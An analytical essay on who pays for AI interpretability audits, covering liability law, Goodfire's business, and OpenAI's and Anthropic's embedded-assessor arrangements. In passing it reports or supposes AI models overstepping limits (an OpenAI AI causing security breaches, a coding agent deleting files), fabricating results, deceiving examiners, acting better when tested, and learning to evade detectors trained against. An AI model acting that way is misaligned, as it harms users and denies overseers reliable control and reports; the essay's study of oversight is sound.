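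Few courts today would expect a developer to have audited its model's internals. Skipping the audit therefore does little to weaken a developer's defense, while an unfavorable report could weaken it a great deal. Developers will have this reason to avoid audits until such audits become customary or the law protects the companies that commission them.

### Privilege, safe harbors and industry standards

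Companies can try to keep an audit confidential by having lawyers commission it, as victims of cyberattacks do with their investigations. This works best when the audit's purpose is legal advice or preparation for a lawsuit. After a 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One tried to withhold a report by the security firm Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered disclosure because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant and would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. An audit done before every release would also look like ordinary business. Legal privilege protects communications rather than the underlying facts, so a plaintiff who got access to the weights could have an expert run the same probe.

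A company that shows its audit report to an insurer or a customer may lose legal privilege over it. If the company keeps the report secret, insurers and customers can't use it, so it won't help the company sell the model or lower its premium.

Legislators could instead protect companies that look for defects. Since 2018 an Ohio law has given businesses a defense against some data-breach suits if their security program follows a recognized framework. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability under that law for certain violations it discovers through its own testing, including red-teaming. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so the protection doesn't extend to a suit by an injured user. A 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would have limited developers' liability for errors when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the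 developers published model cards and specifications. Companies could meet all of these conditions without an internals audit.

A legislature could make an internals audit a condition of such protection. Developers facing billions of dollars in claims might then gladly pay for one, even without customer demand. But they would also have an incentive to choose the cheapest audit that qualified, and with today's methods it would be hard to write a requirement that guaranteed a useful one.

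A narrower option is to let victims sue as before but keep the audit out of the trial. American law does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about accidents, and a 2005 statute gives similar protection to some safety analyses that hospitals share with specialized organizations. Plaintiffs can still use ordinary records of what happened. A similar rule for AI would remove much of the legal risk of commissioning an audit, but plaintiffs would lose evidence that might be the only proof of a hidden defect.

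Even without new legislation, a developer that followed a respected industry standard can present this as evidence of reasonable care, and a plaintiff can use a breach of the standard as evidence of carelessness. Industry custom has a more limited role in strict liability cases, though the California Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that it can be relevant when a jury weighs a design's risks and benefits.

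Following custom is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court thought the precaution so plainly worthwhile that the whole industry had fallen behind. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

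*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm.

Suppose an internals audit costs $2 million and, after good behavioral tests, would reduce the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 2%. The audit would prevent an expected $1 million of harm, so a developer could reasonably skip it. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the expected benefit would be $10 million, and skipping the audit would be careless. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and nobody can yet estimate the probabilities with much confidence. The value of an internals audit is also less obvious than the value of a radio to a tugboat. A plaintiff who accused a developer of failing to examine its model's activations would have to show that an available method would probably have caught the defect, and that the developer's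 behavioral tests could not have caught it for less.

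## Who pays for interpretability now

Interpretability research attracts substantial funding, although insurers, buyers and courts have asked for little evidence about the internals of AI models. Most of the publicly known funding comes from investors and AI developers, who usually pay for it for reasons other than auditing.

### Goodfire's investors and customers

Goodfire is the best-known company that specializes in interpretability. Three people started it in June 2024, including Tom McGrath, who had co-founded Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, says Goodfire raised $7 million that August. Anthropic invested in the next round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a further $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25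 billion, from investors including Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

These rounds add up to $207 million, but investors are betting on future customers, and the latest announcement gives no revenue figure. Prices from 2025 suggest sales of the basic service were small. That year, Goodfire charged $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens to use its platform, Ember, depending on the size of the model being studied, and limited each customer to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who ran the more expensive model at that limit all year would have paid about $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed 3,000 such customers to take in $150 million. It now prefers to work closely with a few partners and may charge them far more.

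Contrary Research also cites an estimate of about $10 billion for the "explainable AI" market in 2025. That figure is poor evidence of demand for mechanistic interpretability, because vendors use the same label for post-hoc explanations such as SHAP scores.

The work that Goodfire has done for named partners, or with its own tools, is more informative:

| Kind of work | Example | Who uses the result |
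|---|---|---|
| Debugging and design | Interpretability-guided training that halved a language model's hallucinations | The model's developer |
| Monitoring | Probes that find personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents | The company running the agents |
| Scientific discovery | Possible markers of Alzheimer's disease, found in a biological model built by Prima Mente | Scientists |
| Assurance for outsiders | Use of Ember by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models | An outside evaluator |

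Assurance is the smallest of these. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists two main uses for its platform: designing models (which includes monitoring them) and scientific discovery.

Much of the discovery work is in biology. With the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Evo 2, a model of DNA. Some of the autoencoder's features matched known parts of the genome, such as the boundaries between the protein-coding and noncoding parts of a gene. Goodfire is doing similar work on genomics models with the Mayo Clinic, and in August 2025 it announced a partnership with Radical AI, which studies materials. These partners want to learn about nature from the models and have little need to know whether a model would deceive a customer.

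### A monitor for personal data

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, is the most detailed example of a business using a model's activations for an ordinary commercial purpose. It wanted a detector to help remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. The detector had to miss almost nothing, run cheaply on every message, and learn from invented examples, because Rakuten did not want to train it on customers' data.

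Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes running each message through a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and training probes on its activations to find personal data. The best probes used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations. The probe scored 96% on a measure that combines missed items with false alarms, compared with 51% for the same small model when it was asked to find the data. Larger models could do about as well as the probe when asked, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

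Rakuten deployed the probes. However, another small model that the team had trained specifically for the task matched them at finding the exact extent of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire acknowledges that such a model is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a company already running probes can add one for a new kind of data at almost no extra cost.

The probes also read the activations of a second model running beside the main model that answers Rakuten's customers, so they reveal nothing about the main model itself. This is convenient for Rakuten, which could replace its main model and keep the same probes. But an auditor who wanted to know whether the agent was deceptive would have to start over with the agent's own model.

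Goodfire's closest competitors were much smaller in 2025 and, according to Contrary Research, did a similar mix of work. Tilde had raised $8 million and was moving from controlling models' behavior to building tools that make interpretability cheaper. Reticular studied models of proteins. Wisent, which had raised at most £500,000, sold guardrails that read a model's activations and change its behavior. None of these businesses depended mainly on outside audits.

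### Why AI developers fund the research

Developers have the weights, the staff and an immediate use for whatever they find. Anthropic already translates activations into text and tries out attribution graphs when it assesses a model before release. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants a "brain scan" that would probably find most kinds of problem in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, though he expected a mature version of the scan to take five to ten years.

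His main reason is safety. A deceptive model would try to behave well when tested, so he compares relying on its behavior to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. His other reason is commercial. He writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers particularly value explanations. He cites mortgage lending as an example of a legal barrier, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

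The requirement to explain lending decisions is a lower barrier than Amodei suggests. An American lender can often find the reasons it must give by changing an applicant's details and rerunning the model. Anthropic would gain an advantage if a regulator rejected explanations found this way and accepted evidence from a model's circuits, or if lenders found the circuit evidence cheaper to defend.

Amodei makes a better commercial argument in the same essay. He says companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on a model's mistakes. A bank might pay a great deal for such limits, since it could then let its coding agent do more without supervision. But setting them would require knowing how the model behaves in nearly all the situations it might encounter, and an explanation of one decision doesn't provide that. Amodei was also urging competitors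 to spend more on interpretability if they didn't want Anthropic to get ahead, so his claim is better evidence of Anthropic's plans than of what customers will pay for.

OpenAI showed its interest in interpretability most clearly in the summer of 2026, when its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire during this period. Altman was particularly interested in the work of researcher Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable.

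OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than four times Goodfire's valuation in its $150 million round, but Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. The price suggests that a developer may value this expertise very highly when its own models have done something it can't explain. But OpenAI would have been buying researchers and tools for its own use, and Goodfire could no longer have audited OpenAI as an outsider.

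Google DeepMind's interpretability team has judged its research partly by whether it helps with practical tasks. In March 2025 it published an update on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. A paying customer might also have deprioritised the method, though Goodfire's results at Rakuten suggest that it still has uses. Amodei urged both Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, but he heads a competitor and is not a neutral judge of their efforts.

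### OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

Developers also decide what outsiders may examine. In September 2026, after details of the attack on Hugging Face became public, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles that include giving it time to fix problems before assessors make them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, whose staff would work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

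| Assessor | Main task | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Outputs from versions saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records |
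| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning text, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Access to analyze model internals |

Of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, only Goodfire has a task that clearly requires activations. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can run independent tests on saved versions of models. Those tests could include reading activations, but the description of Apollo's first stage doesn't mention them. METR can sample outputs from saved versions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to reasoning text and transcripts, not to weights or activations.

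Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire therefore has the least responsibility of any of the assessors to inform outsiders, even though it has the clearest access to internals. A bank or insurer would benefit if OpenAI fixed a problem that Goodfire found, but it might never learn how serious the problem was or what Goodfire could not check.

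Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks, so Transluce has to pay its staff from other funds. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. This money is for outside scrutiny in general, so METR can spend it on behavioral tests or interviews if those answer its questions better than examining activations would. If OpenAI pays Goodfire for its part of the program, that would be demand for work on internals, but from a developer improving its own models.

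### What assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask all the assessors to remove confidential information and delay publication. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

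Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. It will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also list the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused, which could help buyers see where the evidence is limited. The restriction on publishing matters because some of the most serious risks arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An internals audit of the finished model would also have come too late.

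NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that assessors' access to OpenAI is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

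Von Arx's complaints are about people and messages, with good reason. Employees can tell an assessor about a problem that nobody thought to include in the terms, while an assessor with activations still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research argues for white-box access because models can behave better when they recognize a test. But even an evaluator that wants activations may ask to talk to the training team first.

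Anthropic offered broader access in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's first assessment under closer access, published in November, was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as investors trust an auditor who has seen accounts they haven't.

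METR's previous work with Anthropic also relied heavily on documents. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR was right to ask for these because the review was about the pace of research, and examining a model's activations would have revealed little about that.

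The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had far less time than the new programs allow. OpenAI gave its three researchers six days, or 18 working days between them. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or roughly 500 working days if they all work full time. OpenAI kept the inquiry this short even though it was willing to consider paying billions of dollars for a company that could help explain its models. The researchers on the inquiry also had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't repeat its actions under different conditions, let alone read its activations while it acted. In July, METR had proposed a list of questions that a thorough investigation of such an incident should answer and described the access investigators might need.

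### What paying customers would ask researchers to do

Customers and safety researchers want different things from interpretability. Rakuten wanted a monitor that was cheap and easy to check. A bank whose coding agent has deleted files wants to know what caused that error, and would like the answer to still hold after the next update. Safety researchers want to detect deception that a model conceals, and some want a full account of how a model works. There is no obvious buyer for solutions to the hardest of these problems, because a company can't easily put a price on deception that nobody has found yet.

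Customers' preference for stable results could draw interpretability companies away from studying the latest frontier models, because a monitor is easier to maintain if it reads a separate, unchanging model. If most customers bought monitors like Rakuten's, these companies could make a good living without learning much about the models that safety researchers worry about. Monitors would also compete mainly on price. A monitor that costs a five-hundredth as much as an AI judge attracts customers because it is cheap, but the low price leaves little profit to fund basic research unless the company sells a great many.

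Before Eric Ho started Goodfire and became its chief executive, he argued in a 2023 article, quoted by Contrary Research, that for-profit companies could grow faster than nonprofits and bring a different pool of money into AI safety. He also thought that companies working on immediate problems would prepare themselves for longer-term ones. His argument about growth and funding has held up well, since Goodfire's last round alone was about twice METR's $71 million in commitments. Whether commercial work prepares companies for longer-term problems depends on whether researchers learn things from it that they can use elsewhere.

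Earlier studies had generally found that probes built on sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary probes and performed worse on unfamiliar data. At Rakuten, they performed better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, which surprised Goodfire's researchers. The researchers suspect this was due to the large gap between synthetic training examples and real messages, along with the use of Japanese. Academic researchers might not have tested those conditions, and they rarely have a company's live data to test them on.

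Biology also gives researchers a better way to check their interpretations. They can compare an Evo 2 feature for part of a gene with what geneticists already know, whereas they have few independent ways to check a language model feature that seems to represent deception. Scientific customers therefore pay researchers to use their methods where mistakes are easier to catch. Some of the tools also carry over to audits. In February 2026 Goodfire published work on collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, which an auditor of a frontier model would also need to do. Success in biology would still not prove that a method works on a model that tries to deceive its examiner, because researchers can't test for that kind of deception in a DNA model.

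The argument against relying on customers is that many would be satisfied with a reassuring explanation. Suppose a rigorous study of the bank's agent costs $200,000 and would save the bank $300,000, while a superficial one costs $20,000 and saves it nothing. If the bank can't tell them apart and thinks half of auditors are rigorous, it expects an audit to save it $150,000. It won't pay $200,000, so the rigorous auditors leave the market. The superficial ones may survive, because a bank that only needs something to show its supervisor might pay $30,000 for a confident report with diagrams of circuits.

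Buyers could protect themselves by planting flaws in models and testing whether auditors find them. This would be a sensible use of pooled money, although planted flaws can be easier to find than real ones. Testing would also be much easier for a monitor than for an explanation. Rakuten can count the addresses a probe missed, but a bank that receives an explanation of why its agent fabricated a result has no list of correct answers to check it against.

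Conflicts of interest make reassuring findings more likely, and Goodfire's are unusually complicated. Anthropic is one of its investors, while OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, considered buying it and has now given it access to model internals. Readers could suspect Goodfire of writing a harsh report on OpenAI to help Anthropic, or a mild one to please a customer. Either suspicion, even if false, could lead an insurer to give the report less weight. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help.

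Debugging creates a further problem for auditors. Goodfire uses interpretability to guide training as well as to inspect the result, as in its work on hallucinations. Training a model against a detector might remove the behavior, or might only teach the model to avoid setting off the detector. Researchers can tell which happened with hallucinations by checking the model's answers against the facts, but they may have no such check for deception, so an auditor who later used the same detector could get a meaningless clean result. Developers will want to train on these signals because it improves their products, so a buyer who wants an independent audit should ask whether the developer has already used the auditor's methods in training.

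Customers' spending is therefore likely to improve the parts of interpretability whose results they can check, such as monitors and discoveries in biology. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire suggest that developers will also pay to understand serious failures. That is closer to what safety researchers want, but a developer can keep most of those findings to itself. Public evidence about deception depends much more on organizations like METR and Transluce, which don't fund themselves by selling their findings.
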